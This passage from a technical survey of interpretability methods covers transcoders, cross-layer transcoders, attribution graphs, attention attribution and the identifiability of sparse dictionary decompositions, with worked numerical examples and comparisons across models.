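Dunefsky and colleagues also tried to work out what some features do without seeing the text that activates them. One layer 8 feature received strong contributions from semicolon features at the same token. At earlier tokens, its inputs came from features for years, surnames and an opening parenthesis. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in academic citations, and its top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is good evidence that the weights carry real information, although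 it is a single case from a small model.

The factorisation has limits even when the arithmetic is exact. Shi and colleagues point out that the fixed weight describes the model only as far as the transcoder approximates the MLP, and that the formula assumes feature $j$ is already active. A contribution of 1.5 won't activate a feature that needs 5, so a positive weight doesn't mean that $i$ activates $j$. Ameisen and colleagues found that the fixed weights alone are often harder to interpret than the contributions on a particular prompt. Many pairs of features with no meaningful relation still have a non-zero dot product because their directions overlap.

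### The layer's local behaviour in a small basis

The second property concerns a single layer. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix that says how each output changes for a small change in each input. Like an SAE, a transcoder is an affine map as long as the active set $S$ stays the same, and its Jacobian is then

$$J(x) = \sum_{i \in S} v_i e_i^{\top}.$$

A transcoder's matrix, like an SAE's, has rank at most $K$, the number of active features. It approximates the layer's response to small changes in its input, whereas an SAE's matrix approximates the identity because an SAE is meant to return its input.

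For a small change $\delta$ in the input, the output changes by

$$J(x)\,\delta = \sum_{i \in S} (e_i \cdot \delta)\, v_i.$$

Near a given input, a transcoder therefore describes the layer's behaviour in a small basis. If $K = 50$ and the stream has 4,000 dimensions, a small change to the input affects the transcoder's output only through its components along the 50 encoder directions. Changes perpendicular to all 50, which span at least 3,950 dimensions, have no effect. Every change in the output is a combination of the 50 decoder directions, and if these are independent, they are a basis for the possible output changes near that input.

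The real MLP has no such limit. Its Jacobian can have full rank because thousands of neurons may respond at once. How much of it a rank-50 matrix can capture depends on how unevenly the layer responds to different directions. If the layer responded equally strongly in all 4,000 dimensions, no rank-50 matrix could have a cosine similarity above $\sqrt{50/4000}$, or about 0.11, with the true Jacobian, where each matrix is treated as one long vector. The maximum is much higher if most of the response is concentrated in a few dimensions.

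In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured this similarity for a public transcoder on Gemma 3 4B and found a low value, about 0.3. Even after optimal rescaling, a matrix with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to its target leaves 91% of the target's squared norm unexplained. The rank limit may be part of the reason. The training loss also measures only the error in the outputs, not how they respond to changes in the input, so the transcoder could learn a different mechanism from the layer's, a problem Olah (2025) also warns about.

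### Relaxing the rank limit

A skip transcoder adds a second path, a single matrix applied to every input:

$$\hat{y} = b + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + \sum_i f_i v_i, \qquad J(x) = W_{\text{skip}} + \sum_{i \in S} v_i e_i^{\top}.$$

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) introduced this design because of the rank limit. The skip matrix can have full rank and can reproduce the part of the layer's response that is the same at every input, so the features only have to describe how the response varies. When we subtract the transcoder's Jacobian at one input from its Jacobian at another, the skip matrix and any features active on both inputs cancel, so the rank of the difference is at most the number of features active on only one of them. Training starts with the skip matrix and all the decoder directions at zero and $b$ at the average MLP output,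 so at first the transcoder outputs that average for every input.

The link between features in other layers still factorises into an activation and a fixed weight, because the skip path is affine. A feature $i$ before the layer can also reach a feature $j$ after it through the skip matrix, which adds $f_i \times (e_j \cdot W_{\text{skip}} v_i)$. But that path has no features we could use to interpret it. For a residual stream with 4,000 dimensions, the skip matrix has 16 million entries, and Paulo and colleagues leave its interpretation to future work. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues include skip transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models.

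A more radical solution replaces single directions with matrices. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each active unit applies its own low-rank matrix to the input, with ranks from 32 to 512 in the best version for Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the same number of active units and parameters, the mixtures had lower error than transcoders, and in a smaller model their Jacobians were closer to the MLP's. But matching the number of active units favours the mixtures, because one unit can do far more than one transcoder feature. The units also have no fixed decoder direction, so the weight $v_i \cdot e_j$ no longer exists and a separate dictionary has to describe their inputs and outputs. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) uses full-rank matrices that share parameters, and reports a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than either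 ordinary or skip transcoders.

### Features that write to several layers

Ordinary transcoders treat each layer separately, so if a model builds up a property over several layers, each layer's dictionary can learn its own version of that property. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a model combines two properties into a third over a few layers. Separate SAEs would describe this with 13 features, but three would be enough if features could span layers.

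A cross-layer transcoder allows this for MLP outputs. Each feature reads the stream at one layer, $\ell_i$, and has a separate decoder direction $v_i^{(m)}$ for that layer and every later layer $m$. The predicted output of the MLP at layer $m$ adds up the contributions of all features that read at or before it:

$$\hat{y}^{(m)} = \sum_{i\,:\,\ell_i \le m} f_i\, v_i^{(m)}.$$

Ameisen and colleagues train all the layers together with the loss

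$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert y^{(m)} - \hat{y}^{(m)} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert v_i \rVert\, f_i\right),$$

where $y^{(m)}$ is the true MLP output, $v_i$ is all of the feature's decoder directions joined into one long vector, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function rises almost in a straight line near zero and then flattens out just below 1. It goes from 0.96 to 0.999 as its argument doubles from 2 to 4, so making a strong feature stronger costs almost nothing. The penalty therefore behaves roughly like a count of the active features and causes less shrinkage than an L1 penalty. Because it includes the length of the decoder, training can't reduce it by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

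The link between two features still has a fixed factor. At the same token position, and leaving attention aside, the contribution of feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ is

$$f_i \sum_{m=\ell_i}^{\ell_j - 1} v_i^{(m)} \cdot e_j.$$

One link can thus replace a chain of nearly identical features. This simplification may also hide steps the model really takes, and Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that the resulting causal description probably differs from the model's actual mechanism.

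Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder for it. On prompts chosen because the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the most likely next token stayed the same 50% of the time. Cross-layer transcoders did better on this test than separate transcoders for each layer. Half is impressive when every MLP is replaced at once, since errors in early layers affect the later ones, but the replacement still can't be used alone in place of the model.

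The extra decoder directions take a lot of memory and compute. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Each direction has 2,048 numbers, so the transcoder has about 20 billion parameters, many times more than the model itself. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. *CLT-Forge* reports that its cross-layer transcoders explain roughly 70 to 80% of the variance.

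### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

A transcoder's simpler connections would be less useful if its features were much worse than an SAE's or its errors much larger. In the first comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and MLP-output SAEs on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, the larger with 1.4 billion parameters. At equal sparsity, the transcoders increased the model's next-token loss by the same amount as the SAEs or less. The researchers also ran a blind test on 50 transcoder features and 50 features from an SAE trained on MLP inputs. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. Of those, 6 transcoder features and 16 SAE features seemed to respond to one token whatever the context.

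*Gemma Scope* found the opposite for Gemma 2 2B a few months later: at equal sparsity, transcoders increased the loss more than MLP-output SAEs did. It suggests several possible reasons. Gemma's MLPs, unlike GPT-2's, multiply two signals together, which may make them harder to imitate. JumpReLU may help SAEs more than transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both methods, which may have put their SAEs at a disadvantage. Either implementation may also have contained an error. Nobody has determined which of these explains the difference, so the two results can't be used together to rank the methods.

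Paulo and colleagues used TopK for all their dictionaries and added skip transcoders to the comparison. In the table, the detection score is an automated interpretability score, and the loss increase comes from replacing the MLP's output with the dictionary's prediction.

| Model and number of active features | Measure | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | Detection score | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
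| | Loss increase | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | Detection score | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| | Loss increase | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | Detection score | 75.8% | – | 79.6% |
| | Loss increase | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Ordinary transcoders had more interpretable features than SAEs but increased the loss more, which agrees with *Gemma Scope*. Skip transcoders did better than SAEs on both measures. Some of the differences may be noise, since the ordinary transcoder did worse with 64 active features allowed than with 32, which should not happen. The skip matrix also helps the skip transcoder without counting towards its sparsity. An SAE can't use one, because a skip matrix equal to the identity would reconstruct every activation perfectly without any features.

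The most closely matched comparison comes from image generation. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion transformer that turns noise into an image over several steps and processes text and image in separate streams. They trained three transcoders and three SAEs at each of three depths in each stream, with the same architecture and training setup, so only the objective differed. In all six settings, the transcoders' trade-off between error and sparsity was about as good as the SAEs' or slightly better. The transcoders and SAEs also received the current step number. Without it, the text-stream transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

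A transcoder can match an SAE even though the SAE is given the vector it has to reconstruct. This is possible because an MLP's neurons respond to directions in its input, and a transcoder computes its features from that input, while an SAE has to recover them from the output, after the neurons' contributions have been added together. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) also finds that transcoders recover an MLP's true directions better than SAEs do, using a model in which those directions are known.

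All these comparisons concern MLPs. An SAE can describe the residual stream, including what attention has added to it, but an ordinary transcoder must be trained to approximate a particular component. Paulo and colleagues note that adding the identity matrix to a skip transcoder's skip matrix makes it predict the residual stream after the MLP, although its features still describe only what the MLP adds.

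## Expressing the model's behaviour on one prompt

Transcoders make the links between features simple, but a large dictionary has a huge number of possible links, and few of them matter when the model chooses a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues therefore work on one prompt at a time, rewriting the model's computation in terms of transcoder features and drawing the result as a graph from the input tokens to the predicted token. Dunefsky and colleagues had already traced contributions through transcoders on single prompts, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) built similar graphs from transcoders and attention outputs. Ameisen and colleagues added cross-layer features and included the transcoders' errors in the graph.

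### The local replacement model

The method starts with an ordinary run of the original model on the prompt. The researchers record each MLP's input and output, every attention score, and the numbers by which the model rescales the stream before each component. They then build a copy of the computation, called the local replacement model, in three steps:

1. They replace each MLP with transcoder features, which read the stream and predict the MLP's output, $\hat{y}^{(m)}$ at layer $m$.
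2. They add back the reconstruction error, $\varepsilon^{(m)} = y^{(m)} - \hat{y}^{(m)}$, where $y^{(m)}$ is the MLP's true output. There is one such vector for every layer and token position, and it stays constant from then on.
3. They freeze the attention scores and the rescaling numbers at their recorded values. Attention heads still carry information between tokens, but how strongly one token attends to another no longer depends on what is in the stream.

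On this prompt, the copy produces exactly the same output as the original. Both start from the same token embeddings. The copy's first attention layer uses the recorded scores, so it adds the same vector to the residual stream as the original's did, and the first transcoder receives the same input as the first MLP. The transcoder's prediction plus the recorded error equals the MLP's output, so the stream entering the second layer is also the same. The same reasoning applies to every later layer.

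That argument holds however good or bad the transcoder is. If its features never fired and it always predicted zero, the error would be the MLP's whole output and the copy would still match the model perfectly. The copy would also match if the features were random. Because the match is guaranteed by construction, it is not evidence that the model computes its answer through these features. A better transcoder only changes how much of the computation passes through features rather than unexplained constants.

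The copy is more useful than a recording because it can respond to changes. If a researcher switches off one feature, later features change, while the errors and attention scores stay fixed. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point but can diverge from it further away. Only interventions on the real model can show how quickly the copy diverges from it.

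### Edges that add up

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the scores of likely next tokens. A feature that is active at two token positions counts as two nodes. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $f_s$ is the source's strength and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount by which the target's pre-activation rises for each unit of that strength. If attention plays no part, $w_{s \to t}$ is the fixed dot product from the previous section. In general, it is a sum over all routes from $s$ to $t$ along which information either stays in the stream or passes through attention heads. Routes through other features don't count, because they have edges of their own.

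Edges from embeddings and errors are computed the same way, except that the whole vector replaces the strength times the decoder direction. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for them. For the output, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the predicted token's output direction minus the average over the vocabulary, so an edge to the output measures how much a source increases that token's logit relative to the average token's.

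With attention and rescaling frozen, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The edges into a feature therefore add up to its input, apart from its own bias:

$$p_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t} + c_t.$$

For example, let the stream have two dimensions, and let feature $t$ have the encoder direction (1, 2), a threshold of 1 and no bias. Ignore the embeddings and suppose that three nodes feed it:

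- Feature A is at the same token, with strength 3 and decoder direction (0.5, 0.25). The dot product with the encoder direction is 1, so the edge is 3.
- Feature B is at an earlier token, with strength 4 and decoder direction (0.5, −0.5), which gives a dot product of −0.5. One attention head copies B's output to $t$'s token with an attention score of 0.5. The weight is −0.25 and the edge is −1.
- An error node at the same token has the vector (0.2, 0.3), so its edge is 0.8.

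The edges add up to 2.8. As a check, the vectors (1.5, 0.75) from A, (1, −1) from B and (0.2, 0.3) from the error sum to (2.7, 0.05), whose dot product with (1, 2) is also 2.8. This is above the threshold, so $t$ is active with strength 2.8.

The sum is exact, but removing an edge's source may not change the feature's strength by the edge's value. Removing A would lower the input to −0.2 and switch $t$ off, so the strength of $t$ would fall by 2.8, not by 3. Removing the error instead would leave an input of 2. The errors in a real graph may be much larger, so a feature can be active mostly for reasons that the graph doesn't explain.

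One backward pass through the frozen model gives the edges from all sources to one target, so the compute needed for the full graph is proportional to the number of features active on the prompt.

### From "Digital Analytics Group" to "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method by having an 18-layer model complete an acronym. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG", a single token in its vocabulary. The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised the answer.

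The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Early features at each word respond to the word itself. Attention heads carry information from there to the last token, where later features promote the word's first letter in the right position of the acronym. For instance, "Analytics" activates a feature that promotes an A in second place. That feature and the ones for an initial D feed features that promote "DA" followed by another letter, and these feed features that promote "DAG". Most of this assembly happens in layer 13 or later.

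Two more groups of features raise the score of "DAG", one because the text is in the middle of an acronym and the other because the acronym begins with N. The word features also have direct edges to the output, which pass through attention heads but no other features. The word "National" has very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

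This account is a simplification, because each step stands for a group of features that the researchers put together by hand. For example, three features fire on "Digital" in response to different spellings and contexts. The researchers merge them into one "supernode" because only the word's initial D matters here. There are six features for an initial D but only one for an A in second place.

Researchers also write the labels themselves, and the labels can be wrong. In a study of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues plotted exactly which pairs of numbers activated each feature and found that they had misread several features when relying on examples of ordinary text. One feature responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, though it had seemed to represent sums ending in 5. There is no such complete check for most features outside arithmetic.

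Labelling and grouping take a lot of work, and researchers have begun to automate them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model for both, and reports useful annotations on 15 existing graphs for a single model. Its grouping method ignores each feature's layer and position, as well as the edges between features, so it uses much less information than a person would.

### Pruning

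Even on a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output along all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for its target, so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1. In the small example, A supplies 3/4.8 of the input to $t$, or 62.5%, B supplies 20.8% and the error 16.7%. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If $N$ is the matrix of shares, then the matrix

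$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

gives the total strength of all paths between any two nodes. The powers of $N$ count paths of one step, two steps and so on. The series ends after finitely many terms because edges never lead back to an earlier layer.

By default, the algorithm keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence on the output, and then the most influential edges among them until those account for 98% of the influence remaining in the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. But a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so making a diagram like the one for "DAG" requires selecting further by hand.

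Pruning to a fixed percentage of influence can leave graphs of very different sizes. In the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], Mazur and colleagues found that graphs for text-stream features were smaller than those for image-stream features before pruning but larger after it. Influence in the text stream was spread more evenly, so it took more nodes to reach 80%.

Taking absolute values means that two strong edges that cancel each other both count as influential, even though their combined effect is zero. This is reasonable for finding competing parts of the mechanism, but it means a node's share of influence isn't its share of the final score.

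### How much the features account for

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence passes through features instead of coming from errors. The replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the output that, traced back through the whole graph, starts at input tokens. The rest starts at error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's incoming edges that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by how much each one influences the output.

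To see the difference, treat $t$ in the small example as the output. Suppose that A gets 80% of its input from token embeddings and 20% from errors, and that B gets half from each. The replacement score is

$$0.625 \times 0.8 + 0.208 \times 0.5 \approx 0.60.$$

The completeness score is a weighted average of the shares of input that don't come from errors. These shares are 0.833 for the output, 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, with weights of 1, 0.625 and 0.208, so completeness is 0.78. It is higher because it counts the link from A to the output as explained even when part of A's own input is not.

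The same gap appears in Ameisen and colleagues' example comparison. They used the 18-layer model and the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Each dictionary had 10 million features in total.

| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders explain almost the same share of each node's input, but cross-layer transcoders explain far more of the influence along whole paths. This is because errors accumulate along a path, and per-layer graphs tend to have longer paths. If a fifth of every node's input comes from errors, 64% of the influence still comes through features after two steps back, and 41% after four. The figures in the table are for one prompt, but cross-layer transcoders also did better on average across a set of 260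 prompts.

Pruning lowers both scores because removed nodes count as errors. On a second acronym prompt, the default setting kept 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70. Raising the node threshold from 80% to 95% kept 236 nodes and raised completeness to 0.87. Ameisen and colleagues don't score their simplified diagrams, which deliberately omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem". The public website Neuronpedia offers versions of both scores for such diagrams. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines these versions so that only features someone has put in a group count as explained.

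Running the transcoders without any error correction is a much harder test. In this test, the largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model matched the model's most likely next token on 50% of selected prompts, although its average reconstruction error was only about 11.5%, with 88 active features per token. Without correction, the later layers receive inputs unlike any in the transcoder's training data. The local replacement model avoids this by correcting every layer, so a readable graph is possible even when the uncorrected version would predict the wrong word.

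Shabalin and Piotrowski class the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, and reserve "replacement" for how closely the uncorrected model's predictions match the original model's. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure how well the transcoders can replace the MLPs, and the two can move in opposite directions. In a joint review of replications by five organisations, Shabalin, Piotrowski, Tigges and colleagues report fine-tuning transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the uncorrected model's predictions closer to the original's. The divergence between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

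The same review found that skip transcoders, which reconstruct MLP outputs more accurately, did not get better replacement scores on GPT-2. The skip matrix also passes on errors from earlier layers, and their contribution doesn't count toward the score.

On some prompts, there are too many error nodes to trace the model's behaviour to its source. Ameisen and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with a scrambled-letter request for malware, which it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the features behind the refusal came from. This is a serious weakness for explaining unusual behaviour, because a transcoder is likely to reconstruct activations badly on unusual prompts.

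A graph can also omit something important without containing large errors. It shows only active features, but a feature's absence may be what matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people suppress features that make the model say it can't answer. Finding the suppressed features required comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin", because a graph of the Jordan prompt alone would not include them.

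### What frozen attention leaves out

In the small example, feature B reached $t$ through an attention head with a score of 0.5. Suppose the head attended to B's token only because of a third feature, C. Without C, the score would be zero and B's edge would disappear. The graph shows what the head carried from B to $t$, but it has no path from C to $t$ to show why the head attended to B's token.

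For some prompts, the mechanism lies entirely in why attention heads attend where they do. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Language models are known to handle such repetitions with induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. The graph has strong edges from "Sally" to the output, but these show only that the model predicted "Sally" because the name appeared earlier. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph linked the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model identified B as the correct option. They say that this limitation makes the graphs essentially useless in many cases.

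Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, respond by splitting up the attention scores themselves. A head first computes a raw score for each earlier token. This is a product of the stream at the token that is attending (the query), a fixed matrix $W_{QK}$, and the stream at the token that it may attend to (the key). If the query contains features $i$ and the key contains features $j$, the raw score is

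$$\sum_i \sum_j f_i\, g_j \left( v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j \right) + \text{terms with biases and errors},$$

where $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the strengths on the two sides. Each term belongs to one pair of features, so researchers can rank the pairs and read off what made the head attend. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs.

For "Aunt Sally", the most important pairs suggest that the heads combine a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose between 3 and 10% of the heads and weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only when calculating those heads' attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice case, the heads attended to "correct answer" features, and moving these features to another option changed the model's answer.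 Error nodes partly hid how the model had worked out which option was correct.

The method also produced an unexpected result. When the researchers asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, features on the word "banana" fed into features for plausible statements. When they asked whether it is red, features on "banana" fed into features for mismatched statements. The difference came from the attention heads that carried the information, not from the features on "banana". One set of heads attended when the colour fitted the fruit, and another set attended when it didn't. A graph with frozen attention would have the right edges here but miss the model's comparison between the colour and the fruit.

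Pairs of features explain raw scores, but a head's final attention to a token also depends on the other tokens' scores. The softmax function turns the raw scores into shares that sum to 1, so a token can gain attention simply because the others score lower. Kamath and colleagues can inspect every token's score by hand, but they have no automatic way to find which comparisons between tokens mattered.

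Later work tries to make attention itself sparser. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention layers with many small units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers used these units with transcoders to find an induction circuit in a two-layer model. The research group OpenMOSS has since combined the two for Qwen3 1.7B. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes the resulting graphs, which list the pairs of features that caused each unit to attend.

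*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that most of its attention scores become zero. In the retrained model, 90% of the attribution comes from 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens than in ordinary GPT-2. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it describes the retrained model rather than the original.

### Graphs built from sparse autoencoders

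Kamath and colleagues built their graphs from SAEs on the residual stream. Two transcoder features several layers apart can be connected through a huge number of sequences of attention heads, which makes it hard to tell how much each head contributed. With an SAE at every layer, each edge spans only one layer, so each path along it passes through at most one head. They had also tried replacing the attention layers with sparse units, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

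The drawback is that the MLPs are again between the features, so one feature's effect on another passes through the model's real nonlinear functions. Samuel Marks and colleagues had the same problem in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which describes the best-known method for building graphs from SAE features. They also include error nodes, so that features and errors together reproduce each activation exactly. Testing every node with a separate intervention would take far too long, so they estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a node changed very slightly.

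A gradient can give a very poor estimate of the effect of a large change. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(f - 2)$ and the feature's strength is $f = 3$. The neuron's output and slope are both 1. Multiplying the slope by the strength gives an estimated effect of 3 for removing the feature, but removing it only lowers the output from 1 to 0. Averaging the slope over many strengths between 0 and 3 gives 1/3, and multiplying this by 3 gives the correct effect of 1, but this method takes more computation.

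Transcoder graphs don't need this estimate for the direct links between features, and Hanna and Ameisen stress that their edges are exact once attention and rescaling are frozen. This is an advantage over SAE graphs, whose gradients only approximate the behaviour of the original MLP. But the edges are exact for the local replacement model, where the transcoder may work differently from the MLP it replaces.

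SAE graphs also make it easier to use units of analysis other than the token. Most graphs have separate nodes for every token, so they grow with the length of the text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) trains an SAE on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn. A 351-token reply then has 128 active features at a layer, compared with about 45,000 feature activations for an ordinary SAE with the same sparsity. The averaged features capture general properties of a reply, such as its topic or the fact that its answer is wrong. They can't describe individual tokens, so a graph built from them won't explain why the model chose a particular word.

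### Planning in models of different sizes

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoder graphs to study whether language models plan ahead. They gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant". The model has to produce "an" before "accountant", so it needs some representation of the noun to choose reliably between "a" and "an".

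The largest model produced "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always produced "a". In the 14-billion-parameter model's graphs, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed features that promote "an". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had similar features, even though they often produced the wrong article.

Hanna and Ameisen then changed these features in the original models. Switching them off made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying their strengths by five made "an" much more likely where a model had failed. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", the more common choice. The effects were also much weaker when they held all other features fixed. This supports the graph, in which "accountant" raises the score of "an" partly through the later features for the article.

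The results for rhyming couplets were more mixed. The larger models had features for the sound of the first line's last word, and replacing these with features for another sound often changed the rhyme in the second line. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it any more likely, so there was little evidence that the models had prepared for it.

Rhyming the couplets also depends on attention. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line end cause the model to attend to the end of the first line, which carries the sound to rhyme with. A graph with frozen attention can show the rhyme features moving from the first line to the second, but not what caused the model to attend to the first line, so Hanna and Ameisen had to establish that step with separate experiments.

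## The assumptions under which the decomposition is unique

An attribution graph describes a model in terms of one particular dictionary. If another dictionary fitted the activations equally well, it would give a different graph, and we would have no good reason to trust either. We therefore need to know whether only one dictionary of the assumed form fits the data, apart from changes to the order of the features and the lengths of their directions. Statisticians call this property identifiability.

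A trained dictionary can miss the true features because the decomposition is not unique, because the training loss is lowest at a different dictionary, or because training stops before reaching the minimum. Most of the available theorems concern uniqueness.

### What each assumption rules out

The proofs differ in their details, but they draw on six assumptions:

1. Every activation is a sum of fixed directions. This rules out properties whose direction changes with their strength or with the context.
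2. At most $K$ true features are active on any input. This rules out activations in which a little of everything is present.
3. Small sets of directions are well separated. This rules out a few directions that nearly coincide or nearly cancel.
4. No two true features always occur together.
5. The active sets and the strengths vary enough. This rules out, for example, features that are only ever on or off.
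6. The reconstruction error is small. This rules out activations with a large part that isn't sparse.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) analyzes when training produces the linear structure in the first assumption. It considers a classification task in which the true label probabilities are a softmax of a linear function of some underlying properties. If the network's final representation has at least as many dimensions as the rank of that function, the best possible network represents the properties linearly, at least in the part of the activation that its last layer reads. The rest of the activation can take any form. With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear. These results describe the final representation of a perfectly trained network, so they don't establish whether the middle layers of a language model have this linear structure.

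The separation assumption has a precise form, the lower restricted isometry property. If $A$ is the matrix whose columns are the true directions, there must be a number $\gamma > 0$ such that

$$\lVert A v \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

for every $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. The number is $2K$ because the difference between two codes with $K$ terms each can have $2K$ non-zero entries. If both codes gave the same activation, $A$ would send their difference to zero, so the difference itself would have to be zero.

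Without separation, even a known dictionary can leave the codes undetermined. For example, a dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), $(2, 1)/\sqrt5$ and $(1, 2)/\sqrt5$. The activation (3, 3) is then 3 times the first plus 3 times the second, but also $\sqrt5$ times the third plus $\sqrt5$ times the fourth. Both codes are exact and use two features, but they share no features. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) use a general version of this example to prove that two SAEs with the same dictionary can assign different active features to the same activation.

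Randomly chosen directions are very likely to be well separated if there are enough dimensions, but nobody can check this property directly for a real dictionary. With 16,000 directions and $K = 50$, there are about $10^{262}$ sets of 100 directions to examine.

The strengths must vary for the decomposition to be unique. If every strength were either 0 or 1 and $K = 2$, a different dictionary with one direction for each true feature and one for each pair could describe every activation with a single term. If the strengths vary continuously, such a dictionary would need infinitely many directions.

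### No rival is both as small and as sparse

Peng and colleagues compare the true dictionary, with $M$ directions and at most $K$ active, with a rival that has $m$ directions and at most $k$ active. Both have directions of length 1, non-negative strengths and the separation property for their own number of terms. They call the rival efficient if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it has the same size and the same maximum number of terms ($m = M$ and $k = K$);
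- it uses fewer terms, whatever its size ($k < K$);
- it is smaller and uses less than twice as many terms ($m < M$ and $k < 2K$).

Another assumption is that the strengths are "$K$-rich". This means that, for every set of $K$ true features, the strengths on inputs that activate no other features do not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces.

Their Theorem 1 then states that any efficient dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly is the true dictionary, up to the order of its features. An exact dictionary of any size must therefore use at least $K$ terms on some input, and one smaller than the true dictionary must use at least $2K$ terms on some input.

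The proof starts with a set $S$ of $K$ true features. On inputs that use only these features, the rival decomposition has finitely many possible active sets. Richness implies that one of these sets must reproduce everything that $S$ can produce. Since the directions in $S$ span $K$ dimensions, that set needs at least $K$ terms.

If the rival has the same size and number of terms, its active set spans the same space as $S$. For $K = 2$, features 1 and 2 span a plane, features 1 and 3 span another, and the two planes meet in the line along $a_1$. The rival has pairs of directions that span the same two planes. It also has the separation property, so the planes can meet only along a direction that both pairs share, and one of its directions must therefore lie along $a_1$. The same argument works for every feature.

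A smaller rival is harder to rule out. The proof links each true direction to the rival directions needed to build it. Any group of up to $2K$ true directions is independent, so it has links to at least as many rival directions as it has members. Any group of up to $K$ fits within a single active set of the rival, so if $k < 2K$ it has links to at most $2K - 1$. Peng and colleagues prove that these two facts imply that every larger group also has links to at least as many rival directions as it has members. By Hall's marriage theorem, each true direction can then be paired with a different rival direction, so the rival can't be smaller. Peng and colleagues have also published versions of their proofs that the proof checker Lean has verified.

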